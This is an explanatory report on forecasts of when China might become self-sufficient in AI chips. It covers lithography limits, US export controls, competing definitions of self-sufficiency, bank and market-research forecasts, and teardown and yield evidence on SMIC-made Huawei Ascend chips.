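# Forecasts of when China could reach domestic AI chip self-sufficiency

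## What an AI chip needs and what self-sufficiency would mean

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors that do the arithmetic for training and running artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. It and its allies have also restricted sales of the memory and factory machines that Chinese companies would need to make their own. The Chinese government has invested heavily in a domestic industry, led by the telecommunications company Huawei with its Ascend line of AI chips. Forecasters disagree about when that industry will be able to meet China's needs, partly because they disagree about factories and machines and partly because they use "self-sufficiency" to mean different achievements.

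### From design to data centre

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished device, which usually holds several dies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, begins its 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia with this ambiguity. The distinction matters when counting production because a factory can make many dies and still deliver few finished chips.

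Production begins with a design. Nvidia and Huawei both design chips and rely on other companies to make them. Huawei's smaller Chinese rivals include Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin, according to The Substrate's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026). The design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Nvidia uses TSMC in Taiwan, and Huawei uses SMIC in Shanghai. The foundry builds up circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and cuts the wafer into logic dies, the parts that do the calculating. A logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so a designer who wants more computing power in one package has to put two or more dies side by side.

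An AI chip's logic die needs fast memory. When a model generates text, the chip repeatedly reads the model's learned numbers from memory, and its arithmetic units sit idle if those numbers arrive too slowly. The usual solution is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of DRAM dies placed right beside the logic die. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers. Nvidia buys its HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In China, CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC are only beginning to make HBM in quantity.

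Packaging joins logic dies and HBM stacks on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which carries thousands of connections too fine for a circuit board. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks in one package, which TSMC assembles with a process called CoWoS. China's established packaging companies are JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. They are now moving into AI chips, as is SJ Semiconductor, according to Liao's *Inside China’s Advanced Packaging Rush*. Epoch AI counts packaging as a relative strength for China, because foreign chip companies sent their assembly work there for decades. But *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, lists CoWoS packaging among severely constrained technologies. Both can be right, since long experience with ordinary packages does not automatically carry over to very large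 ones full of expensive parts.

Finally, manufacturers wire the finished chips into systems. Nvidia's standard unit is a rack of 72 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 weaker chips over 16 racks.

### Nodes, light and multipatterning

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process, or node, in nanometres (billionths of a metre). A lower number means that more transistors, the tiny switches inside a chip, fit into the same area. The names stopped matching any real dimension long ago, so transistor density is a better way to compare processes. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's N3P process, used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, fits 113 million.

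Much of that difference comes down to lithography, the step that prints the circuits. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, which works like a stencil, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. A formula known as the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature the machine can print:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

*The Gaps in the New China Lithography*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains the terms in the equation CD = k₁λ/NA. CD is the size of the feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, expresses how much light the optics can collect. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the process. Printing a smaller feature therefore requires a shorter wavelength, a larger NA or a lower k₁, but k₁ soon reaches its limit because it cannot go below 0.25.

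The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. In 2003 the Dutch company ASML, which now dominates the market, developed immersion lithography, in which the light passes through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the numerical aperture could not exceed 1 without water, but reaches 1.35 with it. At that aperture, the formula gives a minimum printable size of about 36 nm. ASML's *Light and lasers* gives 38 nm for 193 nm light.

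Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Even at a numerical aperture of 0.33, far below that of the best DUV machines, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 10 nm. EUV light is hard to make and steer. ASML's machines hit droplets of molten tin with laser pulses 50,000 times a second to create a plasma that emits it. Most materials, including lenses, absorb this light, so the machine guides it with extremely smooth mirrors in a vacuum. ASML is the only company that sells such machines. Each has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on a network of about 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

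A factory without EUV can still get below the 38 nm limit by multipatterning, or building up one layer of the pattern in several passes. The most important version here is self-aligned quadruple patterning. The factory prints a set of lines, coats their sides and removes the originals, leaving the coatings as new, finer lines. Repeating the coating and removal produces four lines for each original. SemiAnalysis notes that TSMC and SMIC both reached 7 nm this way, and argues that immersion DUV could economically print even the finest wiring of TSMC's 5 nm process.

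Chipmakers can go beyond 7 nm without EUV, but each wafer needs more steps. These take factory time, and where a layer needs more than one exposure, each has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. EUV reduces both the number of steps and the build-up of alignment errors, according to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. According to TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China's Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025), cost and yield problems make multipatterning with DUV increasingly hard to sustain below 7 nm. (Yield is the share of dies, stacks or packages that work.) Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade.

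### What each shortage does

A finished chip needs all its parts at once, so the scarcest part sets the number of chips. Ignoring losses in packaging, the arithmetic is:

chips = the smallest of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (good HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packages the packagers can assemble)

If memory is in short supply, a new logic factory may add nothing to AI chip output for a year or two. Epoch AI thinks high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is Huawei's scarcest input in 2026.

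The shortages also affect the quality of each chip, and designers can trade quality against quantity. A company with too few logic wafers makes fewer chips. If its wafers come from an older process, it gets fewer transistors per square millimetre. It can compensate with larger dies, but these are more likely to contain defects. If HBM is short, the designer can switch to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of memory used in phones. Epoch AI believes Huawei did something close to this with the Ascend 950PR, which has as much memory as the older 910C but half the bandwidth. Packaging limits how much silicon fits into one device, and a packaging failure is expensive because it wastes working logic and memory.

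Makers of both logic and memory chips need lithography machines. According to AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Chinese-made immersion DUV machines would let China produce more AI chips, while Chinese-made EUV machines would let it produce better ones in large numbers. Most of the forecasts make the same distinction.

For mass production, a lithography machine's speed matters as much as how fine a line it can draw. In 2025 the Hangzhou city government announced an electron-beam machine that could draw lines 8 nm wide, and Chinese media presented it as a way around the export controls. But an electron beam draws a pattern point by point, while an EUV machine exposes a whole pattern at once. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore judged the machine useful for research and for making masks, but unsuitable for mass production.

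### The controls that created the problem

The restrictions came in four main steps.

- **June 2019: EUV machines.** ASML's Dutch licence to export an EUV machine to a Chinese customer expired unused, and the government did not renew it. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* traced the decision to an American lobbying campaign that began in 2018. Washington had to lobby because it had no way to block the $150 million sale directly.
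- **October 2022: AI chips and chipmaking tools.** The US government began to require licences for advanced AI chips and for equipment going to advanced Chinese factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds: logic chips with modern transistor designs at 16 or 14 nm and below, and DRAM at 18 nm half-pitch or less. Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial.
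- **October 2023: loopholes.** Nvidia could no longer get around the rules simply by selling chips just under the performance limit, because a second limit now applied to performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) also announced controls on more types of tools and on sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.
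- **December 2024: HBM.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, and put 140 more entities on the trade blacklist.

Washington has since given China limited access to some Nvidia chips, but the position on EUV has not changed. ASML said in June 2026 that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

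The gaps between these dates gave Chinese companies time to buy. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, by AI Futures Project's count, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 rule took effect. Chips made in China today may therefore depend on machines and memory that China can no longer buy.

### Four meanings of self-sufficiency

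Ryu Yongwook, a specialist in US-China technology rivalry at the National University of Singapore, told DW in *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026) that China was "nowhere near" self-sufficiency in chips. Self-sufficiency can mean at least four things, and whether he is right depends on which one is meant.

The loosest definition is market self-sufficiency, in which Chinese-designed chips account for most of Chinese buyers' spending on AI chips. Market researchers and banks usually forecast this share. It does not depend on where a chip's components were made, so an Ascend with a Taiwanese logic die and Korean memory counts in full.

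Production self-sufficiency is stricter and requires Chinese factories to make the chips from Chinese dies and Chinese memory. The difference may be large. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000. The paper suggests that the department may have counted only chips from a wholly Chinese supply chain. If that guess is correct, the two figures are consistent, and only about a quarter of that year's Ascend chips would meet the stricter test.

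Tool self-sufficiency requires chip factories to run on Chinese machines. China's 7 nm chips don't meet this standard, because SMIC made them with ASML's DUV machines. Progress varies widely by type of machine. TrendForce put the Chinese share of the home market in 2025 at 75% to 90% for low-end and mid-range machines that strip off the light-sensitive coating, 50% to 60% for cleaning and etching machines, and close to zero for advanced lithography machines. The lithography figure may be out of date, since TrendForce (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that China has begun mass-producing its own immersion DUV machines. Chinese machines may also need foreign supplies. AI Futures Project puts domestic producers' share of the light-sensitive coatings for DUV machines below 1%.

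A country that doesn't make enough of its own chipmaking tools can still make chips for years, as long as its imported machines keep running, but it cannot easily expand production. Tool self-sufficiency therefore matters more for forecasts of 2032 than for forecasts of 2027.

The last meaning is parity, where Chinese output matches American output in total computing power. Parity compares what the two countries' chip companies can get made, wherever that happens. Nvidia's logic dies come from Taiwan and most of its memory from South Korea, made on machines from the Netherlands. The United States buys these from allies, so it would itself fail the production and tool tests.

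### Counting computing power in H100-equivalents

To compare output in computing power, one needs a common unit, because an Ascend and a Blackwell differ far too much to count as one chip each. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it by peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format now common in AI:

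H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second, compared with the H100's 1,979 trillion, so it counts as about 0.5 H100e.

An invented example using this unit shows how far apart market self-sufficiency and parity can be. A country's data centres spend $40 billion a year on AI chips, half on imports and half on 1 million home-made chips at $20,000 each. Each home-made chip is worth 0.5 H100e, so domestic output is 500,000 H100e a year. The leading country makes 5 million chips a year worth 4 H100e each, or 20 million H100e. The first country then bans imports, but its factories are already at full capacity, so the other $20 billion goes unspent.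 The home-made share of spending rises from 50% to 100%, while domestic output is still 2.5% of the leader's and the data centres get less computing power than they did before the ban.

The real figures are not so different. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia 5.9 million, worth 23 million H100e. That puts Huawei below 4%. (It is a ratio between two companies. Both countries have other chip designers, so it is only a rough guide to the national gap.)

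The H100e is based on the processing performance listed on a chip's specification sheet and leaves out memory bandwidth. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Washington think tank IFP, points out that Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same processing performance, which gives them the same H100e. But the H200 is better at running models, and IFP attributes this to its memory, which has six stacks of newer HBM compared with the H100's five. Huawei's two versions of the Ascend 950 also share a compute die, but one has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth of the other. The choice of unit can also change how China compares with the US. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its 2028 output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in processing performance and 3.2% in memory bandwidth.

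Networking is also missing. Large training runs spread the work over tens of thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results and sit idle while they wait for data. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, any chip can reach any other at full speed. Huawei plans much larger systems, with 8,192 chips in late 2026 and 15,488 in late 2027, but traffic between distant chips in these systems has to pass through shared links that may be congested. It is hard to tell how much of their theoretical performance they will achieve in practice, because Huawei has not published the relevant measurements.

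Software can also affect performance more than a whole generation of hardware. On the same type of Nvidia rack, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips probably deliver less in practice today than their H100e figures suggest.

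## Market forecasts of the share of Chinese demand met by Chinese chips

Investment banks and market research firms give the earliest dates for Chinese self-sufficiency in AI chips. They measure market self-sufficiency by the share of Chinese demand that Chinese suppliers meet (the self-sufficiency ratio). Morgan Stanley expects the ratio to reach 86% by 2030. Bernstein, a research and brokerage firm, expects Chinese supply to overtake Chinese demand in 2028. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) is the most optimistic and forecasts that domestic chips will make up nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026.

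TrendForce expects the share of Chinese demand met by Chinese chips to pass a level this year that Morgan Stanley does not expect until 2030. Much of the disagreement is about what to count as supply and demand.

### The forecasts and their assumptions

Morgan Stanley's 86% comes from *China's AI Accelerators*, an April 2026 report to investors by Chan, Yu and colleagues. They forecast a total Chinese market of $67 billion in 2030, which would put Chinese suppliers' sales at about $58 billion. The bank expects those suppliers to sell about $21 billion in 2026, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, which cites the Financial Times. Sales would have to grow by about 29% a year to reach the 2030 figure.

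An earlier Morgan Stanley forecast had the share of Chinese demand met by Chinese chips rising from 33% in 2024 to 76% in 2030. A summary by index.vn gives one figure that grows from $6 billion to $51 billion by 2030 and another that reaches $67 billion. The first is probably Chinese suppliers' sales and the second total Chinese demand, because 51 ÷ 67 is 76%.

The $51 billion is based on Morgan Stanley's assumption that Chinese production at 12 nm and below would grow from 8,000 wafers a month in 2023 to 20,000 in 2027 and 50,000 in 2030, with yields improving to around 50%. The $67 billion seems to come from the budgets of cloud companies. The bank expected them to invest $130 billion in 2030 and spend 51% of it, or $66 billion, on AI chip infrastructure. "Demand" here means what Chinese companies will probably spend, though they might need far more to match the computing power of their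 American competitors.

Bernstein's forecast has circulated mostly in second-hand summaries, including one by aigazine and a forum post by gotodistance, in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. Together they give these figures, from which the ratios follow:

| Year | Chinese supply | Chinese demand | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $16 billion | $37 billion | 43% |
| 2026 | $19 billion | not given | – |
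| 2027 | $39 billion | $69 billion | 57% |
| 2028 | $91 billion | $88 billion | 103% |

The figure for 2027 fits an earlier Bernstein note, *China AI*, in which Lin, Rasgon and Zhu (2025) expected the ratio to rise from 17% in 2023 to about 55% in 2027. The forecast for 2028 is more striking because it has Chinese supply more than doubling within a year. Zuhair reports in *China’s AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand* that Bernstein expects Huawei's shortages of factory capacity and HBM to be over by then. If the shortages last and supply stays at its 2027 level, the ratio for 2028 falls to 44%.

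The two banks also disagree about demand, with Bernstein's forecast for 2028 about a third higher than Morgan Stanley's for 2030. The $58 billion in sales of Chinese chips that Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2030 would cover only about 65% of the demand Bernstein expects two years earlier. A bank can therefore forecast a high share for Chinese chips because it expects relatively low Chinese demand for computing power.

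TrendForce has changed its forecast for 2026 twice. In December, TrendForce (2025) expected domestic chips to take about 50% of the high-end market and imports such as Nvidia's H200 nearly 30%. By June it had lowered the foreign share to 21%, with 56% going to Chinese chip suppliers and 23% to chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves, according to Deng (2026) in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. These June figures are for AI servers, so they may not cover quite the same market. In August, when TrendForce considered further H200 shipments to China highly uncertain, it raised the domestic share to nearly 90%. Part of the increase since December therefore reflects expected imports that did not arrive. Chinese output is also growing, and TrendForce expects Chinese companies' shipments of high-end AI chips to rise by more than 83% in 2026, according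 to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

### Who counts as a Chinese supplier

Chan and colleagues include Iluvatar among the domestic vendors, although TSMC makes some of its chips. They recommend its shares partly because TSMC's capacity is more dependable than that of Chinese foundries. Cambricon also relied on foreign foundries before it began moving production to SMIC in 2025. That move brought China closer to production self-sufficiency but did not change a ratio based on the vendor's nationality.

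The same is true of memory. Chan and colleagues' cost estimates list HBM3 or HBM3E for most of the newer Chinese chips, although China still made little HBM. If the supply of foreign memory ran out, the ratio would not reflect the shortage until sales fell.

Goldman Sachs's forecast, which counts wafers instead of sales, puts self-sufficiency much later. The bank expects Chinese supply of wafers at 7 nm and below to grow by 46% a year through 2035, according to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026). Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* reports that the bank expects demand to grow by 17% a year, so the unmet share of demand falls from 92% in 2025 to 34% in 2035. The forecast covers more than AI chips, since phones and other products also use these wafers. But wafer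 supply is a closer measure of self-sufficiency in production than sales are, and by that measure China would still not be self-sufficient in 2035.

### The ratio for 2025

Lin and colleagues published enough detail to calculate the share for 2025 under different assumptions. Before the United States banned sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China, they expected Chinese demand of $39.5 billion, with domestic suppliers meeting $14.6 billion (37%) of it. They estimated that the ban would add $1.5 billion to those suppliers' sales but leave $12.6 billion of demand unmet, so buyers would get only $26.9 billion worth of chips.

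| Case | Chinese suppliers' sales | Divided by | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 allowed | $14.6 billion | demand, $39.5 billion | 37% |
| H20 banned | $16.1 billion | demand, $39.5 billion | 41% |
| H20 banned | $16.1 billion | total sales, $26.9 billion | 60% |

The ban increases Chinese suppliers' sales by about 10%, but their market share rises from 37% to 60%, almost entirely because Nvidia loses sales. An analyst who measures demand by actual purchases would report great progress that year, even though Chinese buyers went without a third of the chips they wanted.

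(In July 2025 Washington had just reversed the ban, and Lin and colleagues expected H20 sales to recover enough for a total of $37 billion.)

This mix-up may already have happened in gotodistance's summary of the later Bernstein forecast, which lists a 58% share for Chinese companies on sales of $16 billion. That is only 43% of the $37 billion the post lists as demand. Since $16 billion is 58% of about $28 billion, the percentage is probably a share of sales rather than demand.

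During a shortage, even a careful estimate of chip demand can understate how much computing power buyers want. Lin and colleagues expected some Chinese companies to get through 2025 by leasing computing power from data centres at home and abroad. When a company rents Nvidia chips in another country, its spending no longer appears as demand for chips in China. Other companies may cut their plans to fit what they can get. TrendForce describes a widening gap between the computing power that China wants and what it can obtain, in the same year for which it forecasts a domestic share of nearly 90%.

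### Different shares for the same year

The estimates of how much of the Chinese market foreign companies still hold vary enormously:

| Estimate | Market covered | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | AI accelerators, in units | Nvidia 55% | Nvidia 34% (first half) |
| Bernstein | AI accelerators | Nvidia 40% | Nvidia 8% |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | AI servers | all foreign 34% | all foreign 21% |
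| TrendForce, August 2026 | high-end AI chips | not given | all foreign just over 10% |

The figures from IDC, another market research firm, are counts of shipments. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports that about 4 million cards shipped in 2025, of which 1.65 million were Chinese. For the first half of 2026, IDC counted 678,000 chips from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei, which had 28% of the market, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

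IDC's count is hard to reconcile with the forecasts. Nvidia's 34% share implies that all companies together shipped about 2 million chips in the first half. Even if Nvidia sold nothing after June, other companies would have to ship about 4.8 million chips in the second half, up from 1.3 million in the first, to bring Nvidia's share for the year down to 10%.

The firms are most likely counting different chips. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they include its most advanced chips, the B200 and B300. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that the company's share in China was zero. The meaning of "high-end" also varies. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, 136% more than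 the year before. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of the Chinese cards that IDC counted.

The Chinese share also depends on whether it is measured in units or money. Chan and colleagues put the Chinese market price of Huawei's Ascend 910C at about $10,000 and Nvidia's H200 at $30,000. If a buyer purchases one of each, the Chinese share is 50% in units and 25% in money. A rise in the price of Chinese chips also increases their share of spending if output stays the same. The price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20% because of strong demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

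By IDC's counts, Huawei's growth and Nvidia's decline contributed about equally to the rise in Huawei's share of the two companies' combined shipments to Chinese buyers. That share rose from about 20% in the first half of 2025 to 46% in the first half of 2026. It would have reached 32% if only Huawei's shipments had changed, and 31% if only Nvidia's had. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000, while Nvidia's fell 44% from about 1.2 million, mainly because export controls limited its supplies. The combined total fell by about 17%.

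### Official targets

China's government has set such ratios as goals for more than a decade. Its industrial plan Made in China 2025 aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2025. That goal covered all chips, most of which are much easier to make than AI chips. A year after the deadline, Ryu still judged the country nowhere near self-sufficient.

A newer target applies directly to AI. The government plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with domestic companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026). The 80% target is close to the banks' forecasts but does not independently support them, because a government can meet a purchasing quota by refusing foreign chips. The quota also makes the forecasts more likely to come true, since it guarantees Chinese suppliers a large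 part of the market whether or not their chips are competitive.

### Buyers are switching

Official pressure only partly explains the change. Fortune also describes a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. They expected domestic products to take 46% of their spending on AI accelerators over the next 12 months, up from 30%, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*. That is a large shift for one year, but foreign chips would still take more than half of that spending. The survey is small and does not seem to cover the big cloud companies that buy most of the hardware.

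Chan and colleagues found that AI developers have a commercial motive to use Chinese chips. At a Morgan Stanley conference, MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese companies that build large language models, said they were willing to use domestic chips if the cost of generating text was competitive. The bank estimates that Chinese chips cost 30% to 60% less to own and run than the Nvidia chips available in China, and that the best of them roughly match Nvidia's A100 and H20 in cost per token. These estimates come from a model that relies mainly on hardware specifications and that the analysts adjusted to fit one published Nvidia result. The estimates exclude Nvidia's newest systems because Chinese companies cannot easily buy them. Chinese chips can therefore be competitive in China even if they are far behind the best chips sold elsewhere.

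The switch to Chinese chips has gone furthest in inference, which means running trained models. Chan and colleagues expect inference to drive the Chinese market, and in their optimistic case Chinese chips are also used for some training. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, makes the same distinction between inference and training. Chinese chips could therefore make up a high share of the total while China still depends on Nvidia to train the most capable models.

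Huawei's orders are probably the best evidence that the demand is real. The company expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. It bases the projection on orders already received from customers including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. That would be more than half of the $21 billion that Morgan Stanley expects all Chinese suppliers to sell. Orders rose after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of its V4 model optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips in April 2026. DeepSeek had earlier tried and failed to train its R2 model on Ascend chips.

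These sales help pay for the next generation of chips and give Chinese programmers a reason to improve the software. Cambricon made its first full-year profit in 2025. Chan and colleagues expect its revenue to more than triple in 2026, from 6.5 billion to 20.9 billion yuan. They also expect a new chip late in the year with about 2.2 times the performance of its predecessor. They recommend Cambricon's shares, and Morgan Stanley discloses that it does business with companies it covers. But they expect a shortage of advanced Chinese factory capacity to hold back Cambricon's sales in 2026. Huawei has the same problem. Even its planned output of the 950PR is likely to fall short of demand, and the number it can deliver depends on SMIC.

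## Evidence from teardowns, yields and wafer capacity at SMIC

SMIC does not publish the yields or capacity of its 7 nm lines, so outsiders have to infer them. They take apart finished chips to find out who made the silicon and how densely the transistors are packed, which gives precise measurements of a handful of chips. They also estimate how many wafers SMIC starts each month and what share of the dies work. These estimates cover the whole output, but they differ by more than a factor of two for the same year.

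### Foreign parts in the Ascend 910C

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the older 910B has one. In August 2025 TechInsights (2025), a Canadian chip-teardown firm, announced that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC logic dies in multiple samples, along with older high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Notebookcheck reported TSMC's reply that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making and selling it.

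Huawei had obtained the dies despite the export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei used a shell company, Sophgo, to buy about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), puts the total at more than 2.9 million dies.

That was probably enough for every Ascend chip Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If the rest of the 2025 chips were 910Bs, Huawei needed 2.0 to 2.2 million dies over the two years. Even if one package in five failed, it would have needed fewer than 2.8 million.

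SMIC was also making Ascend dies. *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, published by Tom's Hardware, cites SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC began to increase production in the third quarter of 2024 and reached hundreds of thousands of units in the first half of 2025. But Huawei could have shipped as many chips in those years with very little help from SMIC, so its shipments are poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do. Forecasters also can't simply extend the growth from 507,000 to 805,000, because much of it drew on a stock of TSMC dies that Huawei cannot replace. Patel and colleagues expected that stock to run out by about mid-2026.

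The teardowns covered too few chips to show what share of 910Cs had Chinese dies. Shipments of the Ascend 950 should be better evidence, since Epoch AI expects that chip to depend much more heavily on SMIC.

### SMIC's processes under the microscope

Huawei's Kirin phone chips show SMIC's own work more clearly. SMIC used its N+2 process to make the Kirin 9000s of 2023 and that chip's next two successors. When the Kirin 9030 came out in late 2025, observers disagreed about whether SMIC had reached 5 nm. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3, a denser version of SMIC's 7 nm technology but still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

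*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports the measurements from SemiAnalysis's own teardown, which compared the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone chip that TSMC made on N6, a process several generations old.

| Measurement | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a standard cell, the basic block of a chip's layout | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
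| Distance between transistor gates | about 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Distance between the lowest wires | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | not given | 113.4 | 107.7 |

From N+2 to N+3, SMIC reduced both the cell height and the gate spacing by 9.5%, which makes a cell about 18% smaller. This made N+3 denser than TSMC's N6, but still only about half as dense as TSMC's N3P, which has 224 million transistors per square millimeter.

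SMIC needs extra manufacturing steps to reach this density. TSMC uses some EUV in N6 and needs only double patterning for its lowest wires, while SMIC needs quadruple patterning for the same layer. SMIC's wires in that layer are closer together than the 36 nm in Intel's newest laptop chips, though Ahmad and Wagner warn that this comparison is cherry-picked, because a chip's density also depends on the layers above.

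The older process also makes chips less power-efficient. Huawei's fastest phone core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core design, so it doesn't reflect SMIC's process alone.

Ahmad and Wagner also estimated how much SMIC could increase transistor density without EUV. N+4 could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's N5, and N+5 could reach 163.6 million by moving power wiring to the back of the wafer. They consider each change needed for N+4 plausible on its own, but together the changes would make the step to N+4 harder than the step from N+2 to N+3, and more layers would need quadruple patterning.

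A teardown cannot measure yield, because every chip on sale has already passed its tests. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the full set of masks for N+3, which helps engineers judge how many things can go wrong, but not how often they do. In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* nevertheless concluded that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips, because such a new and complicated process would give low yields on dies much larger than a phone chip's.

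### Die size and yield

The simplest yield formula shows why size matters so much:

Y = exp(−D × A)

Y is the share of dies that work, D is the average number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. The formula assumes that defects land at random and that a single defect ruins a die. D × A is the average number of defects per die, and exp(−D × A) is the chance that a die has none.

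Epoch AI works through an example based on the Kirin 9020, which has an area of 137 mm², or 1.37 cm². It assumes a yield of 70%, which is an illustration rather than a measurement. Solving for D gives:

D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.26 defects per cm²

At the same defect density, a 400 mm² die yields exp(−0.26 × 4.00), or about 35%, and a 665 mm² die about 18%.

Larger dies also waste more of the wafer's round edge. A common approximation for the number of dies that fit on a wafer of radius r is πr²/A − 2πr/√(2A). With a radius of 150 mm, it gives these results:

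| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 51 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |

One wafer would supply about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs, each with two logic dies. A 950 has 40% less logic silicon than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s would still provide about twice as much working logic silicon in total. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 because of yield.

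That choice suggests that Huawei expected SMIC's defect density to stay high enough to keep yields on large dies poor. With only 0.05 defects per cm², the two die sizes would yield 82% and 72%, and Huawei would gain much less by shrinking the die.

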